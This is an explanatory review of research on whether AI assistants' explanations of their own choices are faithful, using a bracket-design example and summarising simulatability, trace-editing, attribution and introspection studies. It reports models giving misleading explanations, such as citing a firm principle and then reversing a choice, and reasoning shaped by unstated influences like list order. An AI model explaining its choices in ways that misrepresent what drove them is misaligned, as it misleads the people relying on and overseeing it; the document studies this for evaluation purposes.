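| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
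| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

NSG rose with every increase in size in the Qwen 3 family, but larger models in the Gemma 3 and Claude families sometimes scored lower. The highest score, 36.5%, came from Gemma 3 4B, not the much larger Gemma 3 27B, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (33.8%). Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reason more made little or no difference. A designer therefore can't assume that the most capable assistant gives the most informative explanations.

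The subject mattered more, with average NSG ranging from 6.0% on the car dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30.4%.

The score also depends on the predictor. With the explanation, Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the five, improved from 65.0% to 76.9% (an NSG of about 34%), while Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, improved from 79.4% to 84.2% (about 23%). All five predictors tended to predict a different answer when the reference model repeated its first one. Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 38.8% of such cases without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting this general tendency, rather than from information specific to how the reference model decides.

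*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes how the NSG can fall even if the explanations get no worse. Training models to act on their stated rules also made them easier to predict for observers who never saw the rules. Their accuracy rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, which lowered the NSG. A low NSG can therefore mean that the model is already predictable, so it doesn't prove that the explanations are unfaithful.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

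Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The label is a little too strong, because it also covers cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

One of these cases is the dilemma in which swapping the genders reversed GPT-5.2's choice. Its explanation before the swap had also included the principle that a car should not deliberately hit pedestrians if it has an alternative, which here was crashing into a barrier. After the swap, it chose to swerve into the pedestrians. Claude Opus 4.5 also reversed its choice, although its explanation had included a principle against "taking active measures to cause direct harm".

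Each model answered each question only once, so a reversal like this could be chance if the model was close to undecided. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 said that its choice was arbitrary. But if chance decided the first dilemma, the model's explanation still misled anyone who relied on it, because it cited a firm principle. The same could happen when the assistant rates two brackets almost equally.

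Random variation in the models' answers doesn't account for most of the errors. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly to estimate the NSG of a predictor that always knew the model's most frequent answer. It would reach 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, whereas the actual scores were about 35% for both.

Attempts to hide sensitive criteria don't seem to explain most of the errors either. In the income task, misleading explanations were about as common when the two people differed in race, sex or age as when they did not. In the breast cancer task, they were 1.8 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy. Explanations of design decisions may also mislead about ordinary technical criteria such as stiffness, so testing only for hidden preferences about brands or list order could miss these errors.

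### Borrowed explanations and self-knowledge

An explanation might help predict a model's other choices only because it contains sensible reasons, whichever model wrote them. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model that gave the same answer but belonged to another family.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation put most weight on her short time at the company, and Sonnet's on her low pay and junior position given her age and education. A second employee had more education and had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would stay, while Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer about the second employee when they read that model's own explanation, and were wrong when they read the other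 model's.

On average, the difference was much smaller. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. For the Gemma 3 models, it was 35.0% and 33.2%, and the other three families had differences between these two. Borrowed explanations provided about 88% to 95% of the benefit of a model's own explanations, so any competent model that had made the same choice could have supplied most of what helped the predictors.

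In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar pattern when models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Step-by-step reasoning from Llama 3 8B raised the accuracy of predictions about that model's answers by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning raised accuracy for other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, probably because it contained useful information about the passage.

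Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage may instead come from models consulting their reasoning traces when they write explanations. This can't explain all of it, because the Gemma 3 models write no such trace and still had an advantage, though only 0.8 percentage points when all four sizes were included.

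Alternatively, the same training may shape both a model's choices and what it writes about them. A model that gives great weight to length of service may also tend to write about it. Its explanations would then be informative even if the model couldn't introspect on how it reached a particular answer.

The borrowed explanations were also a fairly weak comparison, because the other models were justifying their own answers and had not studied the reference model. An outside model that had seen a hundred of GPT-5.2's earlier answers might well predict GPT-5.2's other choices better than GPT-5.2's own explanations do. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs, but matching a single answer is not enough to establish that.

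### How far this carries over to designers

Explanations may help people less than they help predictor models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be chance in a study of this size. Language models making the same kind of prediction gained 15 to 30 percentage points. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation that turned out not to matter.

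The format of the tasks is less of an obstacle, because most used written descriptions of 8 to 13 features, and a designer could describe two catalogue parts in much the same way. But most of Mayne and colleagues' questions had a correct answer, and a choice between a lighter and a stiffer bracket may not. Explanations helped least on the car dilemmas, the only dataset without correct answers. That is discouraging for design, though the dilemmas' moral subject may be the cause. NSG was also low, at 9.4% and 2.9%, for two models on a set of questions about social stereotypes.

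An explanation can score high without describing how the model decided. Suppose a catalogue always lists the lighter bracket first and the assistant always recommends the first one. "Because A is lighter" would then predict every choice correctly, although mass did not affect any of them. Cases taken from real records are realistic, but they also preserve coincidences like this. Conversely, a faithful explanation can be too narrow to help. "A's mass of 240 g was decisive" may be true, but no one could use it to predict how the assistant would choose between brackets of 300 g and 310 g.

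### A test with pairs of brackets

A tester could start with 100 pairs of brackets from a catalogue and record the assistant's recommendation and explanation for each pair. The tester would then make two new versions of each pair, one that replaces a bracket with a similar part that differs in one or two properties, and one that only reverses the order. The assistant should judge each new pair several times, each time in a fresh conversation, and the tester should use its most common recommendation.

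A new pair is more informative if the explanation changes what someone would predict, because the assistant's choice then shows whether the prediction based on the explanation was right. The original bracket A weighs 240 g, takes 6 hours to print and has a stiffness of 8 kN/mm. Suppose the tester replaces B with a bracket C that weighs 230 g, takes 7 hours to print and has a stiffness of 7 kN/mm. Someone who knows only that the assistant preferred A to B would probably predict A again, since it prints faster and is now also stiffer. Someone who has read "because A is lighter" would predict C.

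*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) selects cases in which the model's behaviour surprises the observer, so that the observer has to rely on the model's reasoning. A tester could choose pairs of brackets this way, but the score would then not represent ordinary pairs.

The predictors could be designers or other models, and both need clear instructions. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which computes NSG for multiple-choice questions, tells its predictor to forecast the other model's behaviour rather than answer the question itself. Without such an instruction, designers might name the bracket they would choose themselves. One group of designers should predict with explanations and a different group without, so that nobody remembers an earlier answer.

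The results might look like this, with invented numbers and one prediction per new pair in each condition:

| What changed | New pairs | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two properties | 100 | 58 | 76 | 0.43 |
| Only the order | 100 | 82 | 82 | 0 |
| All pairs | 200 | 140 | 158 | 0.30 |

When only the order changes, everyone predicts the same bracket as before. They are right about 82 pairs and wrong about the 18 in which the assistant switched. An explanation that mentions only mass, stiffness or print time can't help people predict those switches. This failure isn't visible in the overall score of 0.30, which looks respectable.

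The tester could then repeat the predictions with explanations from another model that had recommended the same bracket. If these led to 156 correct predictions instead of 158, nearly all of the improvement would have come from general engineering reasons. The assistant's explanations would still help predict its choices, but they would contain little that only the assistant could have supplied.

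Complete designs are harder to test, because an observer can't reasonably predict an entire interface. For open-ended tasks, Chen and colleagues suggest showing the observer the model's real output among several decoys. If an assistant explains that it kept a checkout page short to reduce the number of steps, the observer could look at four checkout pages for a new shop and try to pick the one the assistant made. The decoys should have more steps but the same visual style. If the style differed, the observer might recognise the assistant's typical colours and layout and find the right design without using the explanation.

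## Did the stated reasoning produce the answer?

An explanation can help a reader predict an assistant's choices even if the assistant made them for some other reason. When a model writes a reasoning trace before it answers, researchers can test more directly whether the answer depends on the trace. They edit the trace, have the model answer from the edited version and see whether the answer changes. Cheah and colleagues call this dependence *causal faithfulness*. They distinguish it from *explanatory faithfulness*, which is whether an explanation reflects how the model made its decision.

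These tests don't suit post-hoc explanations, which come after the answer. They also require control over the trace, so a designer whose assistant shows only a summary cannot run them, because editing the summary leaves the trace unchanged.

### Four ways to alter a trace

Suppose the bracket assistant receives the figures for A and B, a load of 4 kN and a deflection limit of 0.6 mm. It writes a short trace, "A deflects by 0.5 mm and B by about 0.36 mm, so both pass. A is 30 g lighter," and recommends A. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed four edits a tester could make to such a trace.

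| Edit | Example for the brackets | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | Delete the sentence about mass | The model had settled on A before it wrote the rest |
| Insert an error | Change A's deflection to 0.8 mm and let the model continue | The model ignores what it has written |
| Paraphrase the trace | Reword both sentences but keep their content | The wording carries information that readers can't see |
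| Replace the trace with filler | Put a row of dots in its place | The model needs the extra computation, whatever the words are |

The last edit, which replaces the reasoning with dots, is useful because any additional text lets the network do more computation before it answers. If dots improved the answers as much as the reasoning does, the improvement would come from computation that the reader can't see.

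Lanham and colleagues tried the edits on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 traces per question, usually three to six sentences long. They cut each trace after every sentence and recorded how often the model still gave its original answer. Their score, the *area over the curve*, is 0 if cutting the trace never changes the answer. It rises when cuts change the answer more often, and when even late cuts change it. They computed the same score for inserted errors.

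| Questions | Score, trace cut short | Score, error inserted | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions from civil service exams | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Text completion | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, where the model would nearly always have given the same answer without the reasoning.

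A second model wrote the errors, and the first model then continued the trace from there. One problem asked for 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of the insertions were plausible mistakes. Some of the remaining insertions may have contained no error, which would make the model look less dependent on its trace than it was.

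Paraphrasing the traces hardly affected accuracy, and replacing them with dots brought no improvement over answering directly. The traces therefore probably did not help by carrying hidden information in their wording, or merely by giving the model more time to compute.

### What an unchanged answer means

If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning trace is edited, the trace may not have contributed to the answer. But the model may also have had another way to reach the same answer. Parcalabescu and Frank point out in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that inserting an error into the trace to test faithfulness assumes the model needs the trace. A model that ignores the error may be relying on the question instead.

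In the bracket example, the tester changes the deflection in the trace to 0.8 mm, but the request still lists A's stiffness as 8 kN/mm. An assistant that still recommends A may have ignored the trace, or it may have divided 4 by 8 again and got 0.5 mm. If it openly corrects the figure in the rest of the trace, the designer should be pleased, but a strict version of the test would count this as unfaithful.

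The tester could learn more by also lowering A's stiffness in the request to 5 kN/mm, which would actually give a deflection of 0.8 mm and put A over the limit. If the assistant now switches to B, deflection does affect its choice, even though it didn't need the sentence about deflection. The trace then correctly names deflection as an influence, although that influence didn't operate through the trace. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning can be faithful even if the model has already settled on its answer, although they see no strong reason to expect it.

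A yes-or-no result also hides gradual effects. *LIFT* (2025), which proposes a training method for more faithful reasoning, scores each cut by the drop in the log-probability of the answer:

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the question, a is the answer, and r₁ to rₙ are the steps of the trace. The score for step i measures the combined effect of that step and all later steps. Suppose the probability of recommending A is 0.60 with no trace, 0.90 after the sentence about deflection and 0.92 after the sentence about mass. Removing both sentences gives a score of log(0.92/0.60), or about 0.43, while removing only the sentence about mass gives about 0.02. Nearly all of the increase in probability came with the deflection sentence, although a reader of the trace would probably think that mass decided the recommendation, since both brackets pass the deflection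 check. The masses in the request could still have contributed to the initial 0.60.

A changed answer shows that the model used the trace, but the trace may still leave out something important. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the filler test to traces that had failed a hint test because the model followed a hint without mentioning it. The filler test replaces a trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. The paper argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

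The two verdicts concern whether the stated reasoning helped cause the recommendation and whether it revealed what else influenced it. List order might lead the assistant to write "saving 30 g matters most here", and that sentence might then lead it to recommend A. Deleting the sentence would change the recommendation, so the sentence helped cause it. But the designer wouldn't learn from reading the sentence that list order had any influence.

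### Tasks that need the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model may rely on its trace more when it cannot do the task well without one. Their algebra and science results fit this idea, as do their comparisons of model sizes. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. In a separate experiment with sums, reasoning changed the answer less often as models grew larger and the sums got easier.

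However, the accuracy gain from reasoning only partly predicts how much the model relies on its trace. Reasoning improved accuracy on the logic questions by only one percentage point, but the model relied on its trace more for those questions than for any other set except algebra. A trace can change many answers and barely affect accuracy if it corrects about as many as it makes wrong.

These numbers come from 2023 models and don't transfer to current reasoning models, which often write far longer traces. The answer might depend more on a long trace, but a long trace also gives the model more chances to recover from an inserted error. If a model can reach its recommendation without first writing a trace, the tester still has little reason to treat the trace as the cause.

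A model probably needs a reasoning trace for design tasks where later steps depend on intermediate results that are hard to work out all at once, such as adding up tolerances across an assembly or following the effects of a changed data format through a dozen software components. It is more likely to manage without one when choosing between two popular colour schemes or putting the search box at the top of a page. These are guesses, and the boundary will move as models improve. For a given assistant, a tester could request recommendations with and without a trace and count how often they differ.

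A single recommendation can also involve both kinds of task. Checking whether each bracket stays within the deflection limit may take several calculations, especially if the brief specifies more than one load. Deciding that saving 30 g matters more than the lost stiffness doesn't require any calculations to be written in the trace. The answer could therefore depend on the written calculations, while the stated trade-off is a rationalisation added afterwards. Corrupting the whole trace would hide this difference, so the tester should edit the calculations and the trade-off separately.

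Splitting a task into smaller questions may make a model rely more on its reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that models changed their answers much more often when errors appeared in this decomposed reasoning than when they appeared in an ordinary reasoning trace. An assistant helping to design a bracket could answer separate questions about deflection, mass and print time before recommending anything. But the more it relies on those answers, the more likely a mistake in one of them is to spoil the recommendation.

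### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank compare how strongly each part of the input affects the answer with how strongly it affects the explanation, rather than editing the trace. Their measure, *CC-SHAP*, works for both reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations. It uses *Shapley values*, which divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input.

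Suppose the brackets differ only in mass and stiffness, and the tester hides one or both sets of figures from the assistant. In this invented example, the probability of recommending A is 0.50 with everything hidden, 0.80 with only the masses visible, 0.30 with only the stiffnesses visible and 0.70 with both visible. Revealing the masses adds 0.30 if they come first and 0.40 if they come second, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.35. Revealing the stiffnesses subtracts 0.20 if they come first and 0.10 if they come second, so their Shapley value is −0.15. The two values sum to 0.20, the full change from 0.50 to 0.70.

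The tester then divides each value by the sum of their absolute values, here 0.50, which gives contribution ratios of 0.7 for mass and −0.3 for stiffness. Next, the tester measures how each part of the input changed the probability of each word in the explanation, computes the ratios in the same way, and averages them. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the answer's ratios and the explanation's ratios. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean closer agreement.

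The explanation "Because A is lighter" might have ratios of 0.9 for mass and 0.1 for stiffness, which gives a score of about 0.87. If the assistant instead writes "A is lighter, though less stiff", with ratios of 0.6 and 0.4, the score falls to about 0.55. Stiffness counted against A in the answer, but the stiffness figures made the words "less stiff" more likely, so stiffness's contributions to the answer and the explanation have opposite signs. The formula can therefore penalise an explanation for stating a drawback, which is a serious weakness when the suggestion involves a trade-off.

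The influence of list order is also hard to detect, because there is no word for the tester to hide. An assistant that favours the first bracket listed could still score well if its answer and explanation respond similarly to the visible figures.

The real procedure works on pieces of text, usually words or parts of words. The number of possible combinations doubles with each piece, so Parcalabescu and Frank test only a random sample. Each example still takes about four minutes. Like the CCT, the method needs access to the model's output probabilities.

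### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A model could produce its answer and explanation through different internal processes that happen to agree, or use the same parameters for both and still contradict itself. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore treat self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not enough to prove it, and expect that a test of faithfulness would have to examine the model's internal workings.

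This objection applies only partly to tests that edit a trace. The model reads the trace before it answers, so if a tester changes one sentence and the answer reliably changes with it, the sentence affected the answer and didn't merely agree with it. The test doesn't show how the sentence affected the answer or why the model wrote it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know whether a trace is faithful to the model's internal reasoning without independent access to that reasoning.

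*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be self-consistent. It accepts that trace tests measure a form of self-consistency and sees this as an opportunity, because a developer could reward a model when the reasons in its trace correctly imply its answer to a changed question. Such training would help a designer who wants to know what the assistant will recommend next. But once developers train on a test, passing it is weaker evidence about anything the test doesn't cover.

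### Whether the tests agree

Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table gives their results on sentence pairs for two versions of one model. The chat version was trained further to follow instructions.

| Test | Llama 2 7B, share passing | Llama 2 7B chat, share passing |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 65% | 52% |
| Hints | 1% | 38% |
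| Trace cut short | 53% | 27% |
| Trace replaced with filler | 57% | 27% |
| Error inserted | 58% | 18% |
| Trace paraphrased | 47% | 71% |

The tests give conflicting results on which version is more faithful, partly because of their design. A model that never changes its answer passes the hint and paraphrase tests but fails when the tester cuts the trace, inserts an error or uses filler. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 100% on the first two and 0% on the other three for this task. These scores reflect how rarely its answers change more than the quality of its explanations.

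*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) also found only weak agreement when it compared its new measure with older ones, using Llama 3.1 8B on logic questions. The correlations were about 0.10 with tests that edit text, 0.25 with a test that makes the model unlearn facts, and 0.30 with one that traces the model's internal circuits. The paper interprets the low correlations as a sign that its measure captures something new. Correlations alone cannot show whether that is true or the measures are mostly noise.

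To test a measure of faithfulness, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) constructs some by giving one copy of a model the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France, and another copy the false fact that London is. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but the explanation "because Berlin is the capital" is faithful only for the first copy. A good measure should score that explanation higher for the first copy than for the second.

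In their February 2025 preprint, Zaman and Srivastava reported that all seven measures they tried, including inserted words, simulatability, CC-SHAP and the four trace edits, often did no better than random guessing. Measures with a continuous score did better than yes-or-no tests, which often produce the same result for the faithful and unfaithful explanations. The result is worrying, but in the main experiments they planted false beliefs through the prompt and used explanations that the models had not written. If a model didn't adopt a planted belief, the supposedly faithful explanation was not faithful either.

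A tester could adapt this idea to design by instructing one copy of the bracket assistant to minimise mass and another to minimise print time. Both should recommend A over B, since A is lighter and prints faster. The explanation "Because A is lighter" would be faithful only for the first copy, and the tester could see which measures detect the difference.

Human judgements are another standard of comparison, though Jacovi and Goldberg's objection makes them a doubtful one. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares automatic scores with human labels and concludes that the scores fail to detect unfaithfulness when models are wrong, which is when a designer would most need a warning.

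Results can change even when researchers keep the basic method and vary only the calculation. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, extended the approach behind CC-SHAP to more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations. They estimated the influence of each part of the input with two methods. LIME hides parts of the input and fits a simple model to the effects, while layer integrated gradients (LIG) uses gradients inside the network. They then compared answers and explanations by cosine similarity, as CC-SHAP does, and by *Spearman correlation*, which considers only the order of importance. Their average scores on common-sense questions were:

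| Method and comparison | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, cosine | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| LIME, Spearman | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| LIG, cosine | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LIG, Spearman | 0.42 | 0.39 |

With LIME, the larger model looks more consistent by cosine similarity but less consistent by Spearman correlation. Admoni and colleagues also found that training could improve the scores, and that the gains carried over to other subjects but not to the other method of estimating influence. The scores were about the same for right and wrong answers, so a consistent explanation does not indicate that the answer is correct.

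Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman correlation to cosine similarity because it separates explanations of the same answer more clearly. For the larger model with LIME, the lowest of five explanations averaged 0.05 and the highest 0.32 by Spearman correlation, compared with 0.08 and 0.09 by cosine similarity. Parcalabescu and Frank found that CC-SHAP varied little between runs while the older tests varied a lot. The narrow range of cosine scores may partly explain this stability, which is less reassuring if the score barely distinguishes good explanations from bad ones.

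### Variation between runs

Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that existing tests are unsuitable for models' explanations of their own outputs. Many of the tests assume that a model that gives a different answer must have reasoned differently, but a language model can give different answers to the same input, or change its answer because of a missing comma or different capitalisation. Removing information doesn't necessarily remove its influence, since a model may fill the gap from what it learned in training. Unnatural edits may also cause the model to refuse, or contain patterns that it exploits.

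The first two problems call for better experiments. Suppose the assistant recommends A in 18 of 20 runs from its original trace, but in only 6 of 20 when the trace contains an error. Chance variation between runs would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The tester could also make 20 runs with a harmless change to the trace, such as a different unit format, to see how much of the effect comes from simply editing the text.

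Repeating the test doesn't solve the third problem. If the assistant still recommends A after the tester removes the masses, it may have guessed them from the brackets' dimensions, or mass may never have affected the recommendation. More runs would confirm that the recommendation is stable but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Sun concludes that no single measure is sufficient for every task. For the brackets, the tester would have to change the masses in the request and, separately, the sentence about mass in the trace, then check whether the two results support the same conclusion.

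## Can a model report the trade-offs it makes?

Changing the masses in a request can show that mass affects the bracket assistant's recommendation, but not how much stiffness the assistant would give up to save a gram. A designer could ask the assistant how much importance it gives to mass, print time and stiffness. To check the answer, a tester needs an independent estimate of these priorities, which the tester can infer from the assistant's choices.

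Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which their choices imply. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models.

### Estimating weights from choices

Suppose a tester shows the assistant 200 pairs of brackets whose mass, print time and stiffness vary independently, and records each recommendation. A *choice model* then finds the weights that best predict these recommendations. A common form is

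log [p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ × Δmass + b₂ × Δtime + b₃ × Δstiffness

Here p is the probability that the assistant recommends the bracket listed first, and each Δ is that bracket's value on one attribute minus the other bracket's. The coefficients b₁ to b₃ measure how much each attribute counts, and b₀ measures any preference for the first position. To put the attributes on one scale, the tester multiplies each coefficient by the range of that attribute's values in the test, then rescales the results so that the largest is 100. The tester separately asks the assistant to report its weights on the same scale. All the numbers are invented.

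| Attribute | Range in the test | Coefficient | Fitted weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 200 to 300 g | −0.06 per g | −100 | −50 |
| Print time | 4 to 10 hours | −0.2 per hour | −20 | −30 |
| Stiffness | 6 to 12 kN/mm | +0.4 per kN/mm | +40 | +90 |

Bracket A is 30 g lighter than B, prints an hour faster and is 3 kN/mm less stiff, which gives 1.8 + 0.2 − 1.2 = 0.8 in A's favour. If b₀ is 0.6, the assistant recommends A with a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.55 when it comes second. Dividing the stiffness coefficient, 0.4, by the weight coefficient, 0.06, shows that the assistant treats 1 kN/mm of stiffness as worth about 7 g. Choosing A saves 10 g for each kN/mm lost, so the assistant favours A.

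The correlation between the fitted and reported weights is 0.89, but the reported weights favour B, because A gains 15 points for mass and 5 for print time and loses 45 for stiffness. The correlation is high mainly because the assistant got the signs right, and any engineer could guess that lighter, faster and stiffer are better. If the tester compares only the sizes of the weights, the correlation is 0.05.

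The question "How important is mass?" is also ambiguous. If the masses in the test ranged over only 20 g, mass would be less important than stiffness, even with the same coefficient. It is clearer to ask how many extra grams the assistant would accept for one more kN/mm of stiffness, and to compare the answer with the fitted exchange rate.

Some models have no stable trade-offs to report. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 choices between hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and four other features. They fitted a choice model to estimate how much each language model would pay for a feature. This worked for Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Several smaller models often picked the first room regardless of its features, and some fits implied that they preferred higher prices. If asked how much each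 feature matters, such a model would give numbers that don't describe any real trade-off.

The weights also depended on the context. The models would pay more for the features when the prompt described a business traveller or included expensive past choices, and less when it described a student or included cheap ones. A bracket assistant's weights could shift similarly if the brief mentions a tight budget, so the tester should ask for the weights under the same brief that produced the choices.

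Under the formula, more of one attribute can always compensate for less of another. But no saving in mass makes up for a bracket that exceeds the deflection limit. The tester should remove such brackets before fitting the model, or the stiffness weight will mix a strict requirement with a preference.

### Planting the weights

Even if reported and fitted weights agree, the assistant may have based its report on a guess about what most engineers want. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ruled this out by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. Each choice involved five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, which they weighted randomly between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

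The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples included only the options and the choices, not the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights it had learned. The estimates correlated closely with the planted weights (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini).

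Next, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models to imagine making such choices but to report only how heavily they weighed each attribute. They made each request in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't infer their preferences by rereading their choices. They then averaged ten reports per character and compared the averages with the learned weights.

| Correlation between reported and learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
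|---|---|---|
| Original model, which never saw the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The low scores in the first row show that general knowledge explains very little of the models' success. For the last row, the researchers gave the models the planted weights of 50 characters as examples of correct reports and tested the models on the other 50. They then swapped the two halves and averaged the results.

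The signs matter here too, although the models had to learn them. With weights spread evenly between −100 and +100, a report that gave every weight the correct sign but the same size would reach a correlation of about 0.87. The correlations alone therefore don't show that the models knew how large each weight was. However, 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, which probably makes the reports look less accurate than they were.

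In a third experiment, the models chose on behalf of 100 new characters without any training on those characters' preferences. Training on correct reports about the original characters raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result matters most to designers, since they usually work with whatever preferences a model already has. It is also the least secure, because the models could have used common sense. A model can guess what Jean Valjean would want from a breakfast cereal, and training may have taught it to express such guesses on the right scale. Comparing these reports with a different model's would have helped test this.

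The best human correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite is about 0.80, so the trained models came close to human accuracy. But the models only had to report general weights for five named attributes, not explain a particular choice. The researchers did not test other kinds of decision process.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports weaker agreement. The models chose between options with four or six attributes, and each choice was largely predictable from their other choices. However, the attribute they named as decisive only partly matched the one inferred from their choices.

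A follow-up to the planted-weight experiments, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), separately scores how well a model's choices match the planted weights and how well its reports match the weights it actually uses. If a company trains an assistant to favour light brackets but it still favours stiff ones, the training has failed. If the assistant then reports that stiffness matters most, its report is still faithful.

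### Matching reports and introspection

Accurate reports may not come from *introspection*, in which a model draws on its own internal states to describe them. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test for introspection. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models to describe his preferences. Three claims about self-knowledge therefore need separate tests.

| Claim | Test for the bracket assistant |
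|---|---|
| Its reports match its behaviour | Compare reported weights with fitted ones |
| It knows more about itself than an outsider could learn | See whether it predicts its own choices better than another model trained on the same record of them |
| Its reports depend on the internal states they describe | Change those states directly and see whether the report changes |

Herrewijnen and colleagues follow Sarkar's argument against the third claim. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model writing an explanation has no access to the parameters, training data or internal activity that produced the answer. Asking for the answer and explanation in one prompt changes both texts but does not give the model this access. Sarkar calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they explain, though he thinks they can help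 users examine the output critically.

The experiment with planted weights is consistent with Sarkar's argument, because a fitted weight summarises many choices and the network can make those choices without multiplying anything by it. But the experiment does show that a report can be informative without describing the mechanism Sarkar means. An accurate summary may be enough for a designer who wants to know how the assistant trades mass against stiffness.

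Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested the second claim. They trained models to predict simple properties of their own answers, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, without writing the answers first. They then trained other models to predict the same properties of the first models' answers. On new kinds of question, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour only 31.8% of the time. More training examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy to no more than about 35%. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama predicted GPT-4o's, so one model's greater general ability can't explain both results.

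*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) suggests that such an advantage could also arise because models with different training data or learning tendencies have difficulty imitating each other. Binder and colleagues have some evidence that a model's self-predictions don't rely on a fixed self-image. After further training that changed GPT-4o's behaviour but included no examples of self-prediction, the model predicted its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (35.4% against 21.7%).

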